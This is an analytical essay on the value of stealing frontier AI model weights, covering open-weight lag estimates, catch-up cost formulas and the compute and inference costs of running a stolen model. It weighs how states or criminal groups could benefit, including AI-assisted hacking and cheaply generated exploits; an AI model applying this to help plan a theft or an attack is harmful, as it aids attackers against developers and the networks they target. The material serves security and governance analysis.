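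The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier in April 2026, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. This is compatible with Epoch AI's four-month figure because CAISI's estimate describes one developer's model. On Epoch AI's index, V4 Pro scored just below what GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier, while Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher than V4 Pro.

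| Measured on | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI index, average since 2023 | October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI index, near-ties count as a match | May 2026 | 4 |
| Epoch AI index, strictly higher score | May 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Public benchmarks, one threshold at a time | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Private benchmarks, one threshold at a time | 2026 | 8–10 |

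In July 2026, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, seemed to make all of these figures out of date. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (the parts of a website that users see). But The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives its score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of expert-level mathematics problems, as only about 39%. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, adds that K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath. K3 therefore had no lag in front-end coding and a lag of more than seven months in hard mathematics.

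K3 scored 157.3 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March, which puts it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. It scored about 5 points below Fable 5, which at 14 points a year is also a little over four months, so the two estimates agree here. Mowshowitz guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the gap was six months, with four as the minimum, and expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

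Four months is therefore close to a minimum for general ability. Six to ten months seems more realistic for difficult work that developers can't easily tune a model for. Even in four months, the frontier's time horizon more than doubles at METR's rate.

### Unreleased models

These lags are all between open-weight models and models that outsiders can test. Developers use their best models internally first and sometimes hold them back, so the true gap is larger.

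Mythos Preview is the clearest example. According to scaling01, Anthropic's own documentation shows that employees had access from 24 February 2026, although perhaps to an earlier version. Anthropic announced it on 7 April for a restricted group. Its first generally available model of about the same ability, Fable 5, followed on 9 June. Someone who stole the weights from inside Anthropic in late February could have been three and a half months ahead of Anthropic's paying customers. (OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in late April, was not far behind.)

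Epoch measures how long ago the frontier was where open-weight models are now. A thief wants to know how long a free model will take to match the stolen one, which is longer than Epoch's lag if open-weight models are improving more slowly than the frontier. scaling01 extended the trends of Moonshot and Z.ai and estimated that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview in late December 2026. That is about 8.7 months after the April announcement, with a range of 6.6 to 12.5 months, and ten months after employees got access. The forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview because Epoch had none.

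When developers hold models back, followers also look closer than they are. The public frontier doesn't advance while developers keep improving their internal models, so the measured lag shrinks even if followers are falling further behind those internal models. According to scaling01, this is the most likely explanation for K3's apparent catch-up.

Banerjee thinks the most worthwhile model to steal is one still internal or under development, if it speeds up research. The lags support this view for other uses too, because the thief can also use an internal model in the months before its release, when even the developer's competitors may have nothing as good.

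### What slows the decline

A thief can improve a stolen model by training it further. GLM-5.3 shows how much this can help. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". The model came out two months after GLM-5.2 and went on to lead the open-weight models on Epoch's hacking index. DeepSeek's V4 Pro rose from 149.2 points in April to 155.2 in an August version. That is a gain of 6 points in under four months, faster than the frontier trend, which rises by about 4 points in that time.

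But the models' own developers did this, and they had the necessary training tasks and staff. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for the model's success is that Z.ai is very good at its job. A state with strong AI companies could probably do something similar with stolen weights, perhaps with distillation from newer models, but a criminal group would struggle.

Better tools and larger budgets also improve a stolen model's performance. Developers surround a model with software that lets it run commands, keep notes and try again after a failure, and this software works on a stolen copy too. AgentLab's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study in which researchers gave GPT-5.3 Codex a budget of 10 million tokens for hacking tasks that it had failed. Its time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the study's doubling time of 5.7 months for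 hacking, that equals about ten months of frontier progress, though some of the gain may come from having a second try. Newer models benefit from the same improvements, so an old model becomes more useful but its rank changes little.

An attacker's surest way to keep up with the frontier is to steal again. Banerjee thinks a developer might tighten its security so much after a theft that attackers get only one chance, but wouldn't be surprised if they got many. An attacker who kept access to the developer's network could replace the stolen copy with each new model, so it would hardly matter that each copy falls behind. If attackers expect only one chance, they have a reason to wait for a model worth stealing.

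### Using the stolen model for AI research

Further training and better tools slow a stolen model's decline, but they don't give the thief a lasting lead. Faster research might give the thief one, which is why Banerjee ranks it as the best reason to steal a model.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the difference. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety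 policy. Outsiders can't check these findings properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Suppose a stolen model doubles a lagging country's research speed, well short of the fivefold speed-up in Banerjee's example, and a free model offers the same speed-up six months later. In those six months the country does research that would have taken it a year without AI, a gain of six months. But free models would have given it some help anyway. If they already made its research 1.5 times as fast, it would have done nine months' worth without the theft, so the theft gains it only three months.

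Even that assumes the thief gets as much out of the model as Anthropic does. Anthropic has plenty of chips for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power would hold research back, but that chips could still become the limit later. A country with few chips would reach that limit sooner and would miss the gains that need a large training run. It would also need good researchers to decide what to try, because models did badly at designing evaluations for METR. Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks its know-how would help a rival even without the weights.

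The research value of a stolen model also fades quickly. Davidson infers from METR's findings that a moderate rise in the capability index recently brought a big increase in how much research work AI can do. If so, a stolen frontier model is much more useful to researchers than a free one from a few months earlier, but it will be much less useful than the frontier models of a few months later.

Another weakness in Banerjee's suggestion that the thief could leapfrog the leader is that the robbed developer still has the model. If AI makes the developer's research five times as fast, a rival without such a model falls behind by four months of ordinary research every month. Stealing the model might keep the rival from falling further behind, which alone could be worth a great deal to a state. But the thief would need some other advantage to overtake the developer, because the developer works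 at the same speed and will soon have a better model.

Research is therefore the best reason to steal a model for a state that wants a lasting place near the frontier. But some harmful uses don't depend on a model's rank, and for espionage a few months may be enough. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. A state with a stolen copy could use the same months to break into networks and stay there after the model had become ordinary. The advantage would be greatest against difficult targets, because free models can already do some of this work. Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

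## How much earlier does a leak put a capability in someone's hands?

Most people who got hold of leaked weights would eventually have had the same capability anyway, by training a model themselves or downloading somebody else's. The leak gives it to them earlier. How much earlier depends on what the capability first cost, how much they can spend, how fast the cost falls, and how soon a developer publishes an equally good model.

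### One curve, two effects

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out the model behind the access and performance effects. It gets from money to performance in two steps. An investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, which depends on the price of chips. Training turns those operations into a model with performance p, which depends on the quality of the methods, f_a:

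p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips get cheaper and methods improve, so the same investment gives higher performance each year. On a graph with investment along the bottom and performance up the side, the whole curve moves. The access effect is its shift to the left, and the performance effect is its shift upwards. Pilz and his co-authors give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

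Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well an AI model predicts text. A capability is something the AI model can do in the world, such as write working code. The analysis is based on the assumption that a capability appears once performance passes some threshold.

Pilz and colleagues then imagine three kinds of actor. Large compute investors spend heavily to push the frontier forward. Secondary actors, such as a company that builds AI into its products, have moderate budgets and don't try to lead. Compute-limited actors are individuals, academics and small collaborations. At the start, none of them can train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, large investors become able to do so first, then secondary actors, and eventually compute-limited actors. By then the large investors have much better models, perhaps with a more dangerous Capability Y.

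Cheaper chips and better methods benefit the leader too, so it stays ahead. If it spends 100 times as much as a small company, and both budgets stay the same, it still has 100 times as much compute ten years later. The small company reaches each capability after a delay. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call that delay the "critical period" and expect it to be short.

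This simple version assumes that budgets are constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency gains, and that actors can use only the models they train. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions later in the paper. Leaders have increased their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens the gap. A developer that publishes its weights removes the cost barrier for everyone at once. The paper discusses theft of weights only in a short paragraph and doesn't work out how much time a thief gains.

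The prediction that a constant budget ratio gives a constant delay fits recent history reasonably well. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) offers a "weak" guess that the compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap hasn't either.

### Ceilings and "meek" models

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so a better digit reader is now worth very little. Near a ceiling, the cost of reaching a given performance can keep falling, which lets more actors reach it, but the leader has hardly any room to improve. Pilz and colleagues distinguish technical ceilings, where the data contain nothing more to learn, from practical ones, where further improvement stops being useful. For example, a voice control system that needs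 to recognise only twenty commands gains nothing from a larger vocabulary.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns could have much the same effect on language models in general. A "meek" model is one with a small, fixed training budget, which they set at $1,000. The leader also starts at $1,000 but multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year for both of them, and algorithms by 2.8. The three researchers then use a published formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text:

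L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, and 1.7 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent is so small that halving the rest of the loss takes nearly 90 times as much compute.

With these figures, both models start 0.85 above the floor. The gap between them grows to 0.20 in a little over three years and then shrinks. By year ten it is 0.09, even though the leader then spends about $340 million on a training run and the meek developer still spends $1,000. In an older version of the formula, which has a smaller exponent, the gap peaks at about year ten.

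But loss is a poor guide to usefulness. A small difference in average loss can hide a large difference in ability. Arithmetic, for example, may affect only a few words in a large body of text. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they are unsure whether their argument holds for models that learn from trial and error or from AI-generated data, as the best models now do. Their evidence is also mixed. On MMLU-Pro, cheap-to-run models had moved closer to the best models, but when they compared models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or growing.

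A follow-up from the same group makes the claim much narrower. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, show that convergence depends on what one measures. They take two developers whose effective compute grows by factors of a and b a year, with b larger than a, and a measure of performance P. The measure is "meek" if the difference in score eventually vanishes:

P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t grows

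Otherwise it is "mighty". Any measure with an upper limit is meek, because both developers approach the same limit. A measure without one is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute (given a mild condition on its shape), and few useful measures grow that slowly.

Whether two models appear to converge can depend on how the same skill is measured. Suppose a task consists of many steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets 99% of steps right looks almost equal to one that gets 99.9% right, but the first has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and the second has an even chance at 693. Accuracy per step converges because it can't exceed 100%, but there is no such limit on the length of task a model can finish, which is what METR's time horizon measures.

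Followers can also fall further behind in time while their scores converge with the leader's. In the group's illustrative projection, a developer with a fixed budget moves along the frontier's path at about 55% of the frontier's speed, so its lag grows by almost half a year each year, even as its success rate on short tasks approaches the leader's.

Convergence would slow a stolen model's depreciation but also make the model less special. Fogelson and colleagues point out that any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion. A chess program stolen fifteen years ago would still beat every human, but nobody would bother to steal it now because equally good programs are free. It would also lose to this year's best program. If better performance stops helping beyond some point, a stolen model near that point stays useful and loses only its rarity. But if the thief wants to beat a rival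 who has a newer model, even a small gap can make the stolen one nearly worthless. Pilz and colleagues give financial trading as a case where a marginal lead brings most of the reward.

### How long until an actor can train it?

The calculation below is an original illustration, not a published estimate. Suppose a capability first costs C to reach, an actor can spend B, and the cost falls by a factor of r each year. After t years the cost is C/rᵗ. The actor can afford it when that equals B, which happens after

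T = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

If a capability first costs $1 billion and a company can spend $10 million, the ratio C/B is 100. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it is $100 million after one year and $10 million after two, so T is two years.

The table gives T in years for other cases. An r of 3 is the older estimate from pre-training alone, 10 is Epoch's overall view, 20 is MIRI's central estimate, and 60 is MIRI's headline figure.

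| Original cost ÷ actor's budget | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 20 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |

A much smaller budget adds relatively little to the wait. An actor with a hundredth of the original budget waits only twice as long as one with a tenth. If the cost of matching the model falls tenfold each year (r = 10), an actor with $1 million is one year behind an actor with $10 million.

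The uncertainty about r matters more. MIRI's 80% interval for r, the catch-up rate, runs from 2 to 200. For a ratio of 100, T is more than six and a half years if r is 2 and about ten months if r is 200.

GPT-3 provides a rough check on the table. According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI's training run cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. The table gives a close figure, 2.1 years, for a ratio of 10 and an r of 3. But a single case based on a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence.

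Better chips or a growing budget would shorten the wait somewhat, but neither changes the overall conclusion. If chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year, an r of 10 becomes 14 when measured in dollars, and the company with $10 million waits 1.7 years instead of two. If the company instead doubles its budget every year, the 10 becomes 20 and the wait is 1.5 years.

In the other direction, T is the date when the actor can afford the final training run, which is before it has a model. The run takes time (Epoch AI uses three months as an example), as do any experiments before it.

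### What a free model does to the answer

Most actors don't have to wait that long, because they can download a model that someone else trained. If an equally capable open-weight model appears L months after the original, nobody who can run it has to wait longer than L. A thief may also get the file some time after the developer first had the capability. If that delay is s, then

time brought forward = (the smaller of T and L) − s,

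or zero if the result is negative.

On Epoch AI's figures for general ability and hacking, L is roughly four to seven months for models that outsiders can use. The newest numbers are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

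In eleven of the table's twelve cells, T is longer than seven months, so L sets the limit. The exception is a ratio of 10 at an r of 60, where T is 6.7 months, still within the range. The company with $10 million would have needed two years to train the model itself, but if an open-weight model matches it after six months, a theft on the first day gains the company only six months. A theft three months later gains it three months.

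The dispute about r also matters less than it seems to because of this, at least for small actors. With a ratio of 100, T is still longer than seven months at an r of 200. If the company can download a model after half a year, it makes no difference whether it could have trained its own after one year or six.

The limit is higher for some thefts. On tests with private questions, open-weight models were eight to ten months behind, and a thief who took a model from inside the developer before its release could gain a similar amount of time. If L is ten months, T becomes the shorter wait in one more cell, where the ratio is 10 and r is 20.

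A rich actor could in principle train the model before a free one arrives. At an r of 10 and an L of six months, it would need about a third of the original budget. A state with half the budget could afford the run after 3.6 months, but three months of training would bring its total wait to 6.6 months, slightly longer than the wait for the free model. So even that state might gain six months by stealing the model.

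A leak may not make a capability available any sooner for uses that the developer allows, because anyone can already pay for access to a model that is on sale. Stealing the model brings forward only the uses that the developer would have refused or watched for.

### Theft and secrecy share the same months

The time an actor gains by stealing a model equals the time perfect security would have kept the capability from that actor. With no open-weight models and a ratio of 100, a theft on the first day gains the actor 50 months if r is 3, but fewer than 14 if r is 60. If an equal open-weight model is released after six months, the gain is six months for either value of r.

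A faster fall in cost therefore makes a theft matter less only because the capability was about to spread anyway. A developer can't consistently say that a theft hardly matters because others will catch up in months, and also that good security will keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for years.

A faster fall in cost probably shortens the open-weight lag too, because open-weight developers must also wait until they can afford a capability. Epoch AI describes Chinese and open-weight developers as having roughly a tenth of the frontier developers' compute. At an r of 10, that gap should mean a lag of a year, which is longer than the lag on most tests. Epoch guesses that training on frontier models' outputs narrows the gap "several times". If it narrows the gap from tenfold to 2.5-fold, the formula gives a lag of ten months at an r of 3, just under five months at 10 and under three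 months at 60.

The five-month figure matches the measured lag suspiciously well. The 2.5 is an arbitrary choice within Epoch's vague "several times", and the calculation partly double-counts the benefit of distillation, because estimates of r already include some of it. The formula does show that L will change if r or the compute gap changes.

### From one actor to thousands

The calculation so far covers one actor. Plotting the number of actors who have the capability at each date shows how a leak differs from a theft.

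Suppose, for illustration, that five actors can afford a $1 billion training run, fifty can afford $100 million, 500 can afford $10 million and 5,000 can afford $1 million. If everyone has to train their own model and r is 10, the number with access grows from five to fifty after one year, 500 after two and 5,000 after three. If someone publishes an equally good open-weight model after six months, all of the 5,000 that have the chips to run it get access then.

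A leak on the first day makes that jump happen six months earlier. Nearly 5,000 actors each gain six months of access, or about 30,000 actor-months in total. A private theft on the same day raises the number of actors with access from five to six, which adds six actor-months.

That comparison misleadingly makes theft look 5,000 times less serious because it counts all actors equally. Most of the 5,000 would never use the model to hurt anyone. If one in a thousand would, the leak gives five dangerous actors a six-month head start. A thief wanted this model enough to steal it, and may be an intelligence service with the staff and chips to use it well. A six-month head start for such a thief could easily matter more than the same head start for five amateurs.

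A secret theft also gives defenders no warning, and it can turn into a leak if the thief publishes the weights or someone steals the thief's copy.

After six months, about as many actors have the capability as would have had it without the leak, but any harm done in the meantime remains.

### Assumptions that could fail

The most important assumption is that developers keep publishing strong open-weight models. If they stopped, the limit of four to seven months would disappear and the table would apply in full. The company with $10 million would gain two years from a theft instead of six months, so secrecy would be four times as valuable against it.

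Companies could stop releasing open weights. In April 2026, Epoch AI described Alibaba as leaning towards closed releases and Meta as changing its mind repeatedly. But Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, in the weeks before its September edition, a major American developer returned to open weights and Washington debated a ban but decided against it. A complete stop seems unlikely while several companies in at least two countries have their own reasons to publish, and a single strong release is enough to restore the limit on how much earlier a leak provides a capability.

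A partial stop is easier to imagine. Developers could keep publishing models but leave out a particular dangerous ability, for example by removing certain biology from the training data. The average lag would then be a poor guide to when free models would gain that ability. A leak of a model that had the ability could make it available years earlier, even if free models kept pace in everything else.

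The formula also uses the same r for everyone, but small actors may have a lower one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that algorithmic gains since 2012 total less than 100-fold for small training runs, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for the field. If r were 1.5 for small actors, one with a hundredth of the original budget would wait more than eleven years to match the model. Falling chip prices would cut that to about six. Such actors depend almost entirely on what others publish or leak, so if open releases stopped, a leak would help them more than the table shows.

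Fogelson and colleagues raise the related possibility that leading developers keep more of their improvements to themselves. Followers would then take longer to catch up, but would still do so eventually as long as some progress reached them.

Finally, r may depend on whether followers can use the frontier models they are trying to match. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could reserve their most powerful models for themselves or for selected customers, which would make distillation harder. The catch-up rate would fall and the open-weight lag would grow. Keeping a model's weights secure would then delay others for longer, but stealing them would also save a thief more time.

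A leak would have the opposite effect on r. Anyone with the weights could generate as much training data from the model as their chips allowed. Followers might then reach the next capability sooner too. The formula leaves this out because it counts only the leaked capability. A thief who kept the weights private could also generate this data, but only the thief would benefit.

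## How far does the cost of running a stolen model limit its use?

A thief who can't afford to run a stolen model gains little from getting its capabilities six months early. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that running costs could become the main expense, which would make model weights less worth stealing.

### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, who studies AI governance at the University of Oxford, starts from a scenario in which developers stop enlarging their training runs. In this scenario, models stay at about the level of GPT-4 and gain new abilities through longer inference. A model might, for example, write a hundred times as much reasoning before it answers.

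A thief in this scenario saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model. Ord estimates that better methods and cheaper chips together cut that cost about fourfold a year, so stealing weights that cost $100 million to produce would save only about $6 million two years later. The thief would still have to pay for all the extra reasoning, and anyone who used the model as heavily as customers use the leading ones would spend far more on inference than the theft had saved.

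Ord offers a rule of thumb for how much ability the extra inference buys:

Effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using ten times as much inference improves a model about as much as using five times as much compute in pre-training, or 0.7 orders of magnitude more. With a hundred times as much inference, the model therefore performs as if its developer had used about 25 times as much pre-training compute. A thief who can't pay for the inference gets only the GPT-4-level model. The 0.7 is a rough average of earlier estimates, which ranged from 0.5 to 1. Ord also warns that extra inference helps most where software can check the answer, and that many techniques stop helping beyond some point.

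The cost of training a model caps the value of its stolen weights only for a thief who could have trained the model instead. A group without chips or skilled staff can't train one, so for them the weights are worth whatever they can do with the model. A rich state could train its own, but stealing the weights saves it months as well as the training cost.

### Did pre-training stall?

Ord's premise looked reasonable in 2025. Unnamed employees of the leading developers had told reporters that bigger pre-training runs were bringing only modest gains. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5 then disappointed many people, and GPT-5 broke a pattern in which each GPT model was roughly a hundred times as large as the last. Had that pattern continued, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken 10²⁷ operations.

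Pre-training kept improving anyway. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's internal measurements of each model's log-perplexity, or loss, before any later training, going back to GPT-3.5. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

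*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a trend to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Some of the gain might come from putting more code in the training data. Anthropic's equivalent figure has been falling too, as Kaplan (2026) reported in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Still, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) seems right that pretraining continues to improve models.

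The premise is better supported for compute than for ability. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including post-training. That is within about a factor of ten of GPT-4, although one commenter thinks Anthropic's largest models used more. The final training run that a thief avoids paying for may therefore be fairly modest, even though Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

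Ord's essay considers a second scenario, in which developers use long inference during training. It is modelled on AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations before each move. Its developers then trained the underlying network to predict the result of the search without doing it, and repeated this process many times. By the end, the network alone played at about the level of a human professional, with a rating of 3,055. With search it reached 5,185, far above any human. Somebody who stole that network could have run it at professional level for almost nothing, but would have had to pay for the search to get superhuman play.

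Language models now seem to combine the two scenarios. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to more compute for reinforcement learning, which changes the weights during training. Ord disagrees. In later essays, summarised in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he argues that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pre-training or inference, and that most recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time the model runs.

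A result from Epoch AI suggests that much of the ability ends up in the weights. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million tokens at its low reasoning setting. A thief who took GPT-5.2 would therefore have needed far fewer tokens per problem for that score than one who took o4-mini. The saving in money was probably smaller than the saving in tokens, because o4-mini was a small, cheap model.

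### What a fixed score costs to run

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, measured how fast running costs fall. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price per token at the time, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell among the best-value models, those that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

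| Benchmark | Fall per year, all models (90% interval) | Open-weight models only | Open-weight, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× (0.7–32) | – | – |

They estimate that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. The open-weight column is a better guide to what a thief would pay, because any company can rent out an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. Once they also remove the effect of cheaper chips, a fall of about a factor of 3 a year remains, which they attribute to better algorithms. That last estimate comes from only 13 data points and is compatible with no fall at all.

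Prices per token have fallen much faster. Epoch AI found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and in December 2024 a small Microsoft model, Phi 4, scored higher for 12 cents. Epoch cautions that the steepest declines were recent and might not last.

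The main reason for the difference is that newer models use more tokens per answer. Scher compared two Qwen models and found that the newer one used about seven times as many tokens on the same tests. If the price per token falls fortyfold but an answer takes seven times as many tokens, the price of an answer falls only about sixfold. Gundlach and colleagues also covered a later period than Epoch did, and nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

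The rate also varies with difficulty. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorted models into market tiers and found that prices in the economy tier halved every 1.1 years. That is much slower than Epoch's figures, presumably because the models within a tier also get better.

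### Why the newest models cost more

The cost of running the best available model has risen 3- to 18-fold a year on the same three benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues explain that this can happen even as prices fall. If inference gets ten times cheaper but the next small improvement takes a hundred times as much of it, the best result costs ten times as much. A thief who takes a frontier model gets it when it is most expensive to use. OpenAI, for example, spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

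Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) examines the same problem using a chart from METR, dividing the cost of each task by the time it would take a person. Grok 4 cost as little as 40 cents an hour on tasks that suited it, but $13 an hour near the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, the same as a human software engineer. o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit.

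Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and warns that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates and perhaps several times too high. The method probably also overstates the costs, because the spending limit behind each point on the chart has to cover the longest tasks the model ever finishes, but Ord divides it by the shorter task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The chart is stronger evidence that costs climb steeply near the limit of what a model can do than it is for any particular hourly figure.

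### Chips for one copy and for thousands

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Frontier developers don't publish the size of their models, but Ord assumes a trillion weights for a GPT-4-level model, and three trillion is a reasonable figure for a larger one. The table gives the minimum number of chips needed to run one copy on two Nvidia data-centre chips, the older H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and the newer B300 with 288. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of one halves the file size but usually makes the model less accurate.

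| Weights | Bytes per weight | Memory needed | 80 GB chips | 288 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 7 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 TB | 13 | 4 |
| 3 trillion | 0.5 | 1.5 TB | 19 | 6 |
| 3 trillion | 1 | 3 TB | 38 | 11 |

A working system needs somewhat more, because its memory must also hold the text the model is processing. Chips like these cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI, so buying enough for one copy costs from about a hundred thousand dollars to more than a million. Many criminal groups could raise that, and renting requires much less money up front. At an assumed $3 an hour per chip, thirteen of the older chips would cost $39 an hour to rent.

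One loaded copy of the trillion-weight model can work on many tasks at once, because the chips can use each weight for several tasks every time they read it from memory. At one byte per weight, a thousand simultaneous agents would need twenty copies, or 80 of the newer chips, if each copy handled fifty tasks at a time. With a separate copy for each agent, they would need 4,000 of the newer chips or 13,000 of the older ones. Fifty is an illustrative figure, and a copy can handle fewer long tasks at once because they take up more memory.

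A developer can do far more than this. Ord cites Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each task needs a hundred times as much inference, that number falls a hundredfold. The same reduction applies to a thief, who will usually have far fewer chips.

### Frontier performance on a gaming card

None of the options in the table fits on a home computer. Yet Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the best open-weight models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. Longterm Wiki preserves a longer account of the finding, which uses the example of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that cost under $2,500. The card could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier on four measures, including science questions and users' votes on chatbot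 answers.

These models had at most 40 billion weights and were not the ones that had set the frontier. A trillion-weight model needs at least fifteen times the card's 32 gigabytes of memory, even at half a byte per weight. Epoch adds that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

Leaked frontier weights are useless to someone with only a gaming computer unless they rent chips, but a small free model will probably have similar benchmark scores within a year. A better-equipped group could shorten that wait by distilling the leaked model into a small one and publishing it. The small model might be worse in general but keep the one ability the group cared about.

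### One attack and mass use

Scher argues that a single attack costs little, citing a study in which language models wrote working software exploits for about $24 each. The UK AI Security Institute has measured the cost of a whole simulated attack at under $200.

Ord's own arithmetic supports this. In his example, a model with 10¹² weights, trained on 10¹³ tokens, writes 1,000 tokens per answer. Leaving out constant factors, inference uses more compute than training only after about 10 billion answers. Counting six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference raises that to 30 billion. Ord adds that someone with a single question could let the model write trillions of tokens before the combined compute for training and inference rose noticeably.

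An attack that used 10 million tokens would take about one three-millionth of the compute used to train this model. If training cost $100 million, the attack would cost about $33 at the same price per operation. Inference uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real cost might be ten times higher, but most attackers could still afford it. Even at o3's $350 an hour, a task that takes an expert 20 hours would cost $7,000. Shah's objection that running costs matter for the hardest tasks applies mainly to attackers who need a great many attempts.

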